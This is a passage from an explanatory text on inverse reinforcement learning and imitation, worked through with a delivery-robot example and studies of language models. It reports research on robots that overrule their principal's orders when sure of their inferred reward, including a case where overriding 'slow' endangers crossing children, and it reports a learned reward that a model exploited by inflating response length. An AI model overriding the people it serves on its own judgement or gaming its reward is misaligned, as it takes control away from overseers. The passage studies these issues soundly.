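The loop also ends reasonably soon. With k features, the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to k/((1 − γ)²ε²), apart from a logarithm. To reach the guarantee with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to record

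m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. Neither formula contains the number of states, so a larger map doesn't require more recordings as long as the features stay the same. The second formula is very cautious, though. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, an allowed loss of a tenth of the highest possible value, and δ = 0.05, it asks for about 19,000 demonstrations.

Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the values of the learned and true policies under the true reward, which is possible only in tests where that reward is known. Comparing the inferred reward with the true one is a poor test because the weights may be wrong while the behaviour is right. Arora and Doshi reject it because rescaling a reward does not change the best policy. They also reject counting the states in which the two policies differ, since a single wrong action in a critical state may ruin the task.

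### Driving nicely and nastily

Abbeel and Ng ran such a test on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. About one region in ten carried a reward, and 30% of moves went in a random direction. Their algorithm came close to the principal's performance after a few demonstrations. Three methods that copied the principal's actions needed far more, but they were crude. One repeated the principal's action in any cell it had a record of and moved at random everywhere else. The other two used a single rule for each region, which was too coarse to match the principal however many demonstrations they had. The result shows the value of a compact description of the reward, but gives less evidence about how a well-designed copying method would have done.

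Their other experiment used a simulated motorway. The car moved at 25 metres per second, faster than all other traffic, and could drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Since it could not brake, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each recording, using 15 features for lane position and the distance to the nearest car. The researchers then picked a policy by inspection.

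| Style demonstrated | Time in collision: driver | Time in collision: learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Stay in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road on the right, but return to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
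| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The last two drivers spent the same share of their time in collisions, but one was aiming at the other cars and the other would not leave the middle lane. The inferred weight on collisions is clearly positive for the first driver and almost zero for the second, whose weight on the middle lane is 0.813. The theory does not guarantee that the weights will make sense, but Abbeel and Ng observed that theirs generally did.

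The match was looser in other respects. The driver who tried to hit cars spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent 32% there. The researchers never wrote down a true reward for any style, so they could report only that each learned policy resembled its demonstration. The approach later worked on a real remote-controlled helicopter. Arora and Doshi describe how researchers inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 features, then used the inferred reward to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

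### A probability for every reward

Unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method measures how sure the agent should be about the reward, through its posterior distribution over reward functions.

With β = 0.5, the delivery robot's owner says "fast" with probability 0.88 under hypothesis A (speed) and 0.12 under hypothesis B (quiet). If the robot starts with even odds and hears "fast", the posterior probability of A is

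(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second "fast" starts from 0.88 instead of 0.5:

(0.88 × 0.88) / (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12) ≈ 0.98

Odds are often easier to work with. Each "fast" multiplies the odds on A by 0.88/0.12, which is about 7.4, and each "slow" divides them by the same number, so one answer of each kind leaves the robot's odds unchanged.

The second calculation is valid only if the two answers are independent once the reward is fixed. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the principal is already trying to collect as much reward as possible, with a policy that does not change over time. An owner who is new in town and tries out roads to learn about them breaks this assumption. So does an owner who has mixed up the names of the two roads, because they will repeat the mistake when asked again. In that case the robot will be 98% sure when it has grounds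 for only 88%.

This approach also makes degenerate rewards less plausible, though it doesn't rule them out. A reward of zero for both roads makes the two answers equally likely. If the owner says "fast" nine times out of ten, hypothesis A makes that record about 39 times as probable as the zero reward does.

When the principal has given few answers, the inferred reward depends heavily on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an agent that knows nothing, a prior concentrated near zero where most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at high and low rewards for tasks with a few goals. They also proved that, when the principal's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm is equivalent to choosing the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which is concentrated near zero. The algorithm's preference for small rewards therefore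 amounts to a belief about what principals value.

Real problems have too many candidate rewards to list, so Ramachandran and Amir sample them with a random walk. Each step proposes a small change to the current reward and accepts it with a probability that depends on how the posterior changes. Computing the new Q-values for each proposal would normally require solving the whole planning problem. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, saves work by keeping the current best policy and revising it only when the change makes some other action better. They proved that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the permitted rewards shrink as the number of states grows. They regard this restriction as harmless because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards, but if β stays the same, smaller rewards also make each recommendation less informative.

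The experiments used two flawed programs as principals on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One had not finished learning its task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the rewards and good policies substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm, which assumes optimal behaviour. In simulated adventure games, a prior that related the rewards of similar states did better than priors that treated every state separately.

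### Planning for the mean reward

An agent that plans for the most probable reward in its posterior can miss the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose the robot gives A a probability of 0.4 and gives 0.3 to each of two versions of B, which differ only in how the owner feels about a third road. A is the most probable hypothesis, so a robot that planned for it alone would take the fast road. But the fast road is worth only 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 on average, while the slow road is worth 6.

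Ramachandran and Amir proved that the agent should plan for the mean of its posterior over rewards. If the agent knows how the world behaves, it can calculate how often a given policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum over states of discounted visits times reward. Because the visits are the same for every candidate reward, averaging the policy's value over the candidates gives the same result as averaging the rewards first. The policy that is best on average is therefore the best policy for the average reward, and the agent has to solve only one planning problem.

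After the owner recommends "fast" once, the mean reward is about 9.05 for the fast road and 6 for the slow one, so the robot takes the fast road. The 9.05 is an average useful for choosing a road, and no owner under consideration values the fast road at that figure. If the owner does value speed, the robot now outperforms them because it does not copy their mistakes.

The argument fails if the agent is also unsure how the world behaves, because the number of visits is then uncertain. Averages over several uncertain steps do not combine so simply, and the number of visits may be related to the rewards. The argument also does not account for what the agent might learn by asking again before it acts.

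An average can also hide a serious risk, so for dangerous tasks Bajgar and colleagues consider the stricter requirement that the policy be close to optimal with high probability. Suppose the robot's regret must be below 1 with at least 95% probability. After one "fast", neither road qualifies, since the fast road has a 12% chance of a regret of 4. After a second independent "fast", that chance falls below 2% and the fast road qualifies.

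### The effect of a wrong β

All these figures assume the robot has the right β. The table shows its confidence in A for other settings when it starts from even odds.

| β the robot assumes | After one "fast" | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 98% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 99.99999% |

If the owner's true β is 0.5, a first answer of "fast" is misleading about one time in eight. A robot that assumes β = 2 calculates the chance as about one in 3,000, so it probably won't ask again.

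With even prior odds and two mirror-image hypotheses, assuming the wrong β affects only the robot's confidence. It still chooses whichever road the owner has named more often. An uneven prior can change the choice itself. Suppose the prior probability of A is 0.2 and the owner says "fast" once. A robot with β = 0.5 raises the probability to 65% and takes the fast road. A robot with β = 0.1 raises it only to 27% and takes the slow road, and it switches only when "fast" answers outnumber "slow" ones by four.

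Setting β too high is dangerous when the answers are poor. Suppose an inattentive owner answers at random. Out of 100 answers, one road will typically get about 8 more than the other. A robot that assumes β = 0.5 multiplies the odds by 7.4 for each extra answer, and ends up with odds of nearly nine million to one in favour of a hypothesis picked by chance.

A wrong β also distorts the robot's estimate of how strong the owner's preference is. Suppose the robot considers every possible difference between the two roads, not just the 4 in hypotheses A and B, and the owner names the fast road 88 times out of 100. These answers imply that β times the difference is about 2. With β = 0.5, the robot correctly infers a difference of 4. With β = 2, it infers 1, and if a toll of 2 is then added to the fast road, it will switch to the slow road and leave its owner worse off by 2 on every trip. With β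 = 0.1, it infers 20 and would pay a toll of 15. More answers to the same question can't correct this, because they determine only the product of β and the difference. The robot would need evidence that links the preference to something in known units, such as whether the owner would pay the toll.

### Unknown roads and missing values

The transition probabilities also affect the inference, since the agent uses them to calculate the Q-values that explain each answer. Suppose roadworks make the fast road worth 6 less under either hypothesis, and the owner knows about them but the robot does not. Given the roadworks, an owner who values speed would say "slow" 73% of the time and one who values quiet 99% of the time, so hearing "slow" should lower the probability of A only from 50% to 42%. The robot, unaware of the roadworks, lowers it to 12%. When the roadworks end, the robot will keep choosing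 the slow road for an owner who may well want speed. Ramachandran and Amir listed a related open question, which is how well an inferred reward holds up when the world behaves differently for the learner than for the principal.

The set of candidate rewards can also be wrong. In Abbeel and Ng's method, this happens when a feature is missing. If the true reward differs from some weighted sum of the features by at most e in every state, the value of any policy is off by at most e/(1 − γ). Comparing two policies can double the error, so the agent may fall short of the principal by up to a further 2e/(1 − γ), which is 20e when γ = 0.9. This is harmless when the missing features are trivial. But if the owner hates having the robot drive past a school and no feature mentions schools, the robot could match the owner's speed and quiet exactly while passing the school on every trip.

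Junca and Leiva remark that choosing suitable features in advance is often difficult. Their method keeps the inferred costs close to a rough initial guess at the principal's costs, which helps only as far as the guess is good. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that needs no hand-picked features. It trains a neural network to tell the principal's states and actions from the agent's, while the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable. This removes the restriction to a narrow class of rewards, but the agent again learns to reproduce what the principal does, which suited the paper's aim of simulating human motorway drivers.

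Bayes' rule cannot reveal that the true reward is missing from the agent's candidates, because the posterior probabilities always sum to 1 over the candidates it started with. Suppose the owner wants speed by day and quiet at night. A robot that considers only A and B, and asks twice in the daytime, becomes 98% sure of A and will then favor speed at night too. If it asks ten times by day and ten times at night and hears ten answers of each kind, its posterior goes back to 50%, even though the owner has been perfectly consistent. The robot could detect the problem by checking how well its best hypothesis fits the answers. Under either A or B, an owner with β = 0.5 should give about two or three contrary answers in twenty, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 29,000.

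## How copying compares with inferring the reward

After the owner has recommended the fast road once, the council opens a third road. It is quicker than the fast road but passes more houses, so a trip along it is worth 12 to an owner who values speed (hypothesis A) and 0 to one who values quiet (hypothesis B). The robot has received no recommendation about it.

One answer of "fast" raised the probability of A to 0.88. The new road is therefore worth about 10.57 on average, against 9.05 for the fast road and 6 for the slow one. A robot that infers rewards takes the new road. If the owner does value speed, the robot gains 2 on every trip. If the owner values quiet and the answer was a slip, the robot earns 0, less than it would on either old road.

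A robot that copies has no example of anyone taking or refusing the new road. It can keep to the fast road and miss the gain under A. Its designer can also give it a measure of how similar two roads are, but that measure then determines which road it takes.

The robot that infers rewards could apply one answer to a new road only because its hypotheses already included a value for that road. Suppose A comes in two equally likely versions. In one, the owner wants speed and would value the new road at 12. In the other, the owner likes the fast road because a friend lives on it, and would value the new road at only 3. One answer of "fast" raises each version to 44%, and the new road's expected value drops to about 6.6, so the robot stays on the fast road. The same answer can therefore imply different values for the new road, depending on the robot's prior.

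### What each method needs

| | Copying | Reward inference |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of how the world behaves | None for cloning; DAgger needs somewhere to practise | A model or simulator, and an assumption about what the principal believes |
| Computation | Fitting a policy to examples | Usually many rounds of planning, for different candidate rewards |
| New situations | Goes by resemblance to recorded states | Can act wherever its candidate rewards and its model still apply |
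| Performance ceiling | About the principal's own level | Above the principal, if the model of their errors is right |
| Typical failure | Drifts into unfamiliar states, or repeats the principal's mistakes | Pursues the wrong reward with confidence |

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) places adversarial imitation between copying and inferring the reward, because it aims to match the expert's behaviour but needs the agent to act during training.

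A copying agent may also have to learn things that make no difference to the principal. Suppose that at each of 20 junctions three roads suit the owner equally well, and the owner picks among them out of habit. At each junction the owner might use one, two or all three of the roads, which gives seven possible habits. Over 20 junctions that makes 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, possible combinations of habits, all of which serve the owner perfectly. To reproduce the owner's choices, a robot has to work out which combination it is seeing, even though it only needs to know which roads are acceptable to make a good delivery.

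In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) proved this for tasks with a single decision. They compared the assumption that the principal's policy belongs to a small known class with the assumption that the reward function does. When the principal always acts optimally, the assumption about rewards is strictly weaker. Under that assumption, they proved, minimising the log loss, the usual rule for cloning, can fail even in simple cases. They also gave a learner that succeeds. With m demonstrations from an optimal principal and |R| candidate rewards, it falls short of the principal by an amount proportional to log|R|/m, however many correct answers each question has.

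This result favours modelling rewards, but only if the reward is simpler than the policy. That seems likely for a mathematics problem, which may have millions of correct write-ups but one standard of correctness. It is less obvious for an owner who likes each road for a different reason. The successful learner also doesn't need to identify the true reward or match how often the principal gives each answer, so it fits neither column of the table.

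### A thin border

For one decision by a Boltzmann-rational owner, a copied policy and an inferred reward contain the same information. With β = 0.5, an 88% chance of choosing the fast road corresponds to a Q-value difference of 4 in its favor. A robot that copies the policy takes the fast road 88% of the time, while a robot that infers the reward always takes it and can combine the Q-value difference with other information.

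*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as two ways to imitate one expert, and judges both by how much the agent's runs differ from the expert's. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, supervised fine-tuning of a language model optimises the same objective as one form of inverse reinforcement learning. The paper then extracts a reward for each word from the fine-tuned model.

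Christiano had reached a similar view of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which he describes on Arbital as a game between a classifier trained to tell the expert from the learner and an imitator trained to fool it. The classifier has to train against every policy the imitator has tried so far. If it trained only against the latest one, the two could cycle, with the classifier losing every time. The imitator ends up reproducing every quirk of the expert that a weighted sum of the features can detect.

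Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues used to simulate motorway drivers, implements this game with neural networks. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) gives the agent's reward as log D, where D is the output of the classifier, called the discriminator. This is technically a reward, since an agent can maximise it, but it describes what the expert wants poorly. If the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the optimal discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The reward is then the same for every action, like the degenerate rewards that explain all behaviour equally well, so it can't guide the delivery robot on a new road.

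The game between the learner and the classifier can also go wrong earlier, when the learner cannot do something the expert does. Christiano's example is a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained against that classifier will try to collect stars and score badly, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing differently.

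Christiano's remedy is *meeting halfway*. The human studies the classifier, sees that it uses stars to tell human play from the learner's, and stops collecting them while still trying to score well. The classifier trains again on the new demonstrations, and the process repeats until the human plays well in a way the learner can imitate. With a linear classifier, the human might simply read the weights. With a neural network, they would need tools to understand what it had learned, and Christiano admits it is hard to know how well this would work without trying it. He suspects that researchers already do something similar informally when they pick tasks their systems can imitate.

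### Liberal and conservative apprentices

If the two methods are hard to tell apart, it may be more useful to distinguish agents by how far they will depart from what the principal does. Christiano draws this distinction with his liberal and conservative versions. The robot that takes the new road is a liberal apprentice. It needs a prior over what its owner might want, a model of the owner's limitations, and a way to average over the remaining possibilities.

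A conservative apprentice must do at least as well as the principal according to every preference function in some large class. Suppose the class contains only A and B, and the owner takes the fast road on 88% of trips. An owner who values speed would be worse off if the robot took it less often, and one who values quiet would be worse off if the robot took it more often. The robot must therefore take the fast road on exactly 88% of trips, which means it also reproduces the owner's slips.

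The new road hardly helps. The robot could match the owner's results under both hypotheses by taking the new road on 59% of trips and the slow road on the rest, but no mixture of the three roads does better than the owner under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other. If the class also includes an owner who agrees with A about the old roads but hates the new one, the robot has to avoid the new road altogether.

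On Arbital, Christiano focuses on the conservative version because he does not trust value inference to judge policies that are very different from the expert's. This limits the AI system to tasks that a human can already do in much the same way. He also describes compromises, such as an agent that considers many possible models of the expert's preferences and limitations and guarantees a good expected result if any one of them is accurate.

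Christiano's guarantee applies to complete runs, which leaves a gap for action queries. An imitator trained against a classifier that can tell good runs from bad ones has to produce good runs. But a classifier may easily distinguish a won game of chess from a lost one and still be unable to tell whether the twelfth move was good. Christiano suggests collecting *justified actions*, in which the expert recommends a step and explains why, so that the learner has more to imitate than the move alone. Each answer would then take the expert more effort.

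### Doing better than the principal

The main attraction of liberal apprenticeship is that the agent might outperform its principal. If the owner values speed, their own choices earn about 9.5 per trip, while a robot that has worked out what they want earns 10.

A copying robot can also earn 10 by taking the road the owner names most often, which removes occasional slips without inferring the reward. Reward inference has an advantage at a junction where the owner has answered only once and slipped, because evidence from other junctions can outweigh that answer. Neither robot automatically corrects a mistake the owner makes every time. To recognise such a mistake, a robot needs a model of how its owner makes mistakes.

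Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* sets out Christiano's argument that this model is the central difficulty. He imagines an agent with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. The agent doesn't need to collect data, choose questions or plan efficiently, but Christiano still regarded the problem as wide open.

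His reasoning starts from the fact that machine learning normally improves by making more accurate predictions. A perfectly accurate model of a human predicts the human's mistakes too, so an agent that acts on it copies the human perfectly but does no better. To do better, the agent must know which parts of the human's behaviour to keep and which to discard. It can't learn this by predicting more accurately, because an error and a strange preference may produce exactly the same behaviour.

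The usual error models assume that people choose rationally, with some random noise added. Christiano accepts that this can be good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company, where human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that may not be directed at any fixed goal.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) formalised the difficulty. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. An agent that has seen the person's whole policy must infer both the reward function and the planner from it. For every possible reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward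 function. An agent that picks a compatible reward function and maximises it may incur at least half the worst possible regret.

In the delivery example, an owner who values speed and answers with β = 0.5 says "fast" 88% of the time. An owner who values quiet and answers with β = −0.5, and so tends to name the road that suits them less, also says "fast" 88% of the time. The agent can't tell these two owners apart by collecting more answers. Adding more roads can resolve some other ambiguities about rewards, but it doesn't help here because the second owner will still tend to name roads that suit them less.

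A preference for simple explanations gives the robot little reason to reject the perverse owner, however far-fetched that explanation seems. Mindermann and Armstrong tested this preference using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. By that measure, the perverse owner is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a couple of minus signs.

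Some absurd explanations are simpler still. One pairs a planner that always chooses the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. This pair takes only slightly longer to describe than the policy itself. No other explanation can be much shorter, because any planner and reward that fit the behaviour together describe the policy. A realistic account of human biases would probably be longer, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

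The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, which is partly a matter of judgement, and it applies to an agent that relies only on observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the agent also needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that it cannot derive from observation. The delivery robot already makes one by assuming that β is positive. Few owners would object to that assumption, and it is enough to rule out the perverse explanation. But the robot still can't tell from it whether an owner who always says "fast" when running late is expressing a preference or panicking.

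### Following orders and departing from them

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines how much an agent could gain by overruling its principal if its model were right, and how much it could lose if the model were wrong. In its setup, a robot receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with robots that estimate the reward from the orders so far and take the best action under that estimate. The obedient robot is not quite a copying agent, because a human tells it what to do every time, but like a copying agent it can do no better than the human's choices.

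They call the extra reward a robot earns by using its own judgement the *autonomy advantage*. They proved that this advantage is never negative for a robot that has a correct model and plans with the mean of its posterior. The advantage is zero throughout only if the robot always obeys, which it does only if the human never makes a mistake. As the robot receives more orders, its estimate converges on the truth, and it comes to follow only the orders that are best.

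After two "fast" orders and then a "slow", the delivery robot is still 88% sure that its owner values speed, so it takes the fast road anyway. In the long run it obeys 88% of this owner's orders and earns about 0.48 more per trip than an obedient robot. The robot can gain more when its owner is more erratic. With β = 0.1, the owner names the wrong road 40% of the time, and the robot's advantage could eventually reach 1.6 per trip. But each order is then such weak evidence that the robot needs roughly nineteen times as many to reach the same confidence. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, Milli and colleagues also found that robots serving less rational humans gained more in the end but took longer to get there.

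A wrong list of features changes how often the robot obeys. The robot follows an order only if some weighting of its features would make that order the best one. Extra, irrelevant features let it make sense of more orders, so it obeys more than it otherwise would, but it still does better than a robot that always obeys. If features are missing, it treats some sensible orders as mistakes, so it obeys too little and can do worse than one that always obeys.

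Suppose that on some mornings children are crossing the fast road, so the slow road is better by 10, but the robot's features don't include children. The owner says "slow", and a robot convinced that its owner values speed takes the fast road anyway. If this happens on more than about one trip in 22, the loss exceeds the gain from correcting the owner's slips. More orders won't necessarily fix this. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a thesis, reports that a robot with an incomplete model of preferences keeps taking suboptimal actions indefinitely.

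According to Milli and colleagues, a robot that plans with the reward under which its orders are most likely, ignoring any prior, should nearly always follow the first order it receives. If it would refuse that order, its features are probably incomplete and it should fall back on obedience. Unlike a robot that uses the posterior mean, this kind of robot also takes the same actions when it has the wrong value for the human's rationality. They advise aiming eventually for robots that judge which orders to follow, and meanwhile building ones that err towards obeying.

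### Improving the principal instead

Copying can also take an agent past the human level if the agent has a better principal to copy. In the scheme that Christiano calls *bootstrapping*, the agent imitates a human who has several AI assistants. The assistants also learn by imitation, so as they improve, the human makes better recommendations, which in turn train better assistants. A chess player might use one assistant to evaluate moves and another to point out what matters in a position. The player would then demonstrate these supporting tasks as well as the moves.

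If a traffic app raises the delivery owner's β from 0.5 to 1, the owner names the right road 98% of the time instead of 88%, and a clone that picks each road as often as the owner names it earns about 9.93 per trip instead of 9.52. The robot doesn't need a model of the owner's mistakes, because the owner corrects them. But the owner has to be able to use the help well, and any bias in the app affects the owner's answers and, through them, the robot.

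Christiano proposed this approach without running an experiment, and called it a big open question whether it could make full use of an AI system's abilities. He also noted that a demonstration could be unconvincing, because in some games, training an assistant to evaluate moves would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with an unnecessary human in the middle. A convincing test would have to show that the human contributed enough to justify the effort.

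Experiments with language models indirectly support half of the idea, that a weaker agent can absorb some of a better principal's skill. The software-repair agents that Li and colleagues trained with DAgger solved far more problems after copying a stronger model. Software tests can't settle the other half, which is whether a person with AI assistants gives recommendations that are both better and still faithful to what the person wants.

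On Arbital, Christiano says the key problem with mimicry is that imitating someone is often harder than achieving the same goal another way. A robot arm may stack boxes well but be unable to move like a human arm. Reward inference has an advantage here even if the agent never outperforms the person it learns from, because an agent that knows the goal can use whatever method suits its abilities.

### Language models trained from demonstrations alone

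Language models are convenient for comparing the methods because they remove one of the handicaps of reward inference. Choosing a word adds it to the text, so the agent always knows the next state. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial that treats supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning. They also cite earlier work in which inverse reinforcement learning, applied to the same fixed set of demonstrations, kept a model's responses varied while maximising its performance on the task.

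*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses the adversarial version. It trains a model using only a judge's estimate of the probability that a response is the reference one, so the model can learn to reason without demonstrations of reasoning.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, take their reward directly from a clone. They first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations. The reward for a response is then the logarithm of its probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the original one:

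r(x, y) = log [ p_clone(y | x) / p_original(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt and y the response. A response earns a positive reward if fine-tuning made it more likely, and the model trains on its own responses with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For example, the delivery robot might choose between the roads at random before cloning and take the fast road 88% of the time afterwards. The fast road would then earn 0.57 and the slow road −1.43. Training on these rewards pushes the robot towards taking the fast road every time. The reward contains no information about the owner that the clone lacked, so any improvement must come from exaggerating what the clone learned or from practising on new situations.

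Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, on 326,000 demonstrations, then trained them further on prompts from a different collection. They tested the models on instruction following, school mathematics, graduate-level science and conversation. Mistral's average score rose from 30.0 after fine-tuning to 32.4 after the additional training. Fine-tuning for six passes through the data instead of two lowered the average to 24.2, so more copying did not produce the same gain.

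The gains were uneven. Llama's score for instruction following rose from 28.4 to 41.5 on the more lenient measure, but its score on science questions answered with worked reasoning fell from 25.7 to 18.3. Longer answers may account for some of the improvement in conversation, where the test reports both a raw win rate and one corrected for length. In a second experiment, in which the models had also learned from 9,000 GPT-4 responses, the raw rate rose for both models (from 14.3% to 23.5% for Llama), but the corrected rate fell slightly for both.

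Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, keep closer to Abbeel and Ng. Their method, PARED, describes each response by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the proportions of several topics, and length. They train a simple classifier on these numbers, their squares and their products to separate the demonstrations from the model's own responses, and use the logarithm of its output as the reward. As the model changes, they retrain the classifier on its recent responses. Because the features have names, a developer can see from the weights which ones raise the reward.

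Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 responses, half for adults and half for children. The learner was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which a judge (another language model) preferred the trained model's response to the original Qwen model's. "Direct reward" means reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, with no classifier. DPO trains the model to prefer each demonstrated response to one of its own.

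| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.9% | – |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct reward | 73.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, the learned reward on its own did worse than fine-tuning, and no better than directly rewarding the two scores it took as inputs. Those scores came from a separate, larger language model, so PARED was not really learning from demonstrations alone. But when used after fine-tuning, the learned reward added nearly seven points, while the direct reward made the fine-tuned model worse. The classifier seems to have learned something about how GPT-5.1 balanced the features, which maximising two of them did not capture. PARED's lead over DPO is less certain,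 since the margins of error overlap. All the comparisons are with the original Qwen model, not GPT-5.1, so they don't show whether the apprentice overtook its principal.

The methods ranked differently in other settings. With a Gemma model, fine-tuning alone had no visible effect and adding PARED raised the win rate to 61.8%, but adding the direct reward raised it to 75.9%. With Qwen and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED alone reached 71.7%, compared with 56.1% for fine-tuning alone and 66.6% for the two combined.

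One experiment shows how a learned reward can fail. Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and left it unchanged while the fine-tuned Qwen model practised. The classifier gave length a positive weight, so longer responses tended to get a higher reward. The model's responses grew from an average of 574 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the classifier scored the model's responses as more typical of the expert than the expert's own, but the model's win rate was 58.1%, well below that of fine-tuning alone.

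Retraining the classifier during practice kept responses near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% in the table. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, giving 83.7% even with a fixed classifier. Without length, PARED also reached 84.6% with no fine-tuning, above the 79.0% for fine-tuning alone. For this model, whether the learned reward beat copying depended on length, one of the eight features.

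## What kinds of answers the principal gives, and what each assumes

So far the owner has mostly answered by naming a road. They could also drive the route themselves, take over the controls partway, tell the robot to "go by the park", or complain after the parcel arrives. All of these are evidence about what the owner wants, but the robot will misread them if it is wrong about which options the owner was choosing between.

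In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) sort the signals a person can give an agent by what the person has to do. A demonstration requires the person to carry out the task, while advice does not. Advice about what the agent should do next is *guidance*, and advice about what it has just done is *feedback*. An action query asks for the narrowest kind of guidance, a single next action. Broader guidance, such as "Head for the bridge", leaves the steps to the agent. Feedback can be a score, or a correction that names the action the agent should have taken.

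### One formula

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) fit a wide range of responses into the Boltzmann-rational model. They treat each response as a choice c from a set of options C, which the person may never have seen written down. A *grounding function* ψ translates each option into something that has a reward, namely a behaviour of the robot or a range of possible behaviours. The probability of the response is then

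P(c | r, C) = exp(β·E[r(ψ(c))]) / Σ exp(β·E[r(ψ(c′))])

The sum is over all options c′ in C, and E is the average over behaviours when an option could stand for several. If the principal names an action in one state, the options are the actions and the Q-value replaces the reward, which gives the formula used for the delivery robot so far. The apprentice then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the reward from the principal's choice.

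Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for using this formula. Suppose the agent knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best option by an amount ε on average. Of all the probability rules that fit this fact, the Boltzmann rule has the highest entropy, and in that sense it adds the fewest further assumptions. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

The table shows what goes into the formula for seven kinds of answer.

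| Answer | Options (C) | What each option is worth | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best action in one state | The actions available there | The action's Q-value | What to do in unrelated states |
| Full demonstration | Every path the principal could have taken from the start | The path's total reward | Rewards that would not change the choice of path |
| Taking over the controls | Intervening, or letting the agent continue | The reward of the path that would follow | Which part of the agent's plan was wrong |
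| Correction | Every adjustment to the agent's plan | The reward of the adjusted plan | Anything that all the adjusted plans share |
| Subgoal or instruction | Every instruction the principal might have given | The average reward of the behaviours that fit it | Which of those behaviours is best |
| Choice between two behaviours | The two on offer | The reward of each | Anything the two have in common |
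| Approval or disapproval | "Good" and "bad" | What the agent did, for "good"; what the principal expected, for "bad" | What would have been better still |

### Reading the answers

When the principal names an action, they look at one situation and the agent observes one word. To interpret that word correctly, the agent still needs to know which options the principal considered. Suppose the earlier example has a third road, worth 12 under hypothesis A (speed) and 0 under hypothesis B (quiet). The robot hears the owner say "fast", whether or not the owner knows about the new road. If the owner has never heard of it, they chose between two roads, and the probability of A rises from 50% to 88%. If they knew about all three, it rises only to 69%, because an owner who wanted speed would probably have named the new road.

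A demonstration has a far larger set of options. Ten junctions with two roads each allow 1,024 routes, and the formula compares the owner's route with all of them, as if the owner had considered each one. Jeon and colleagues note that the person helpfully searches through options that nobody could list for them, but that the agent has to guess what those options were, and a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference.

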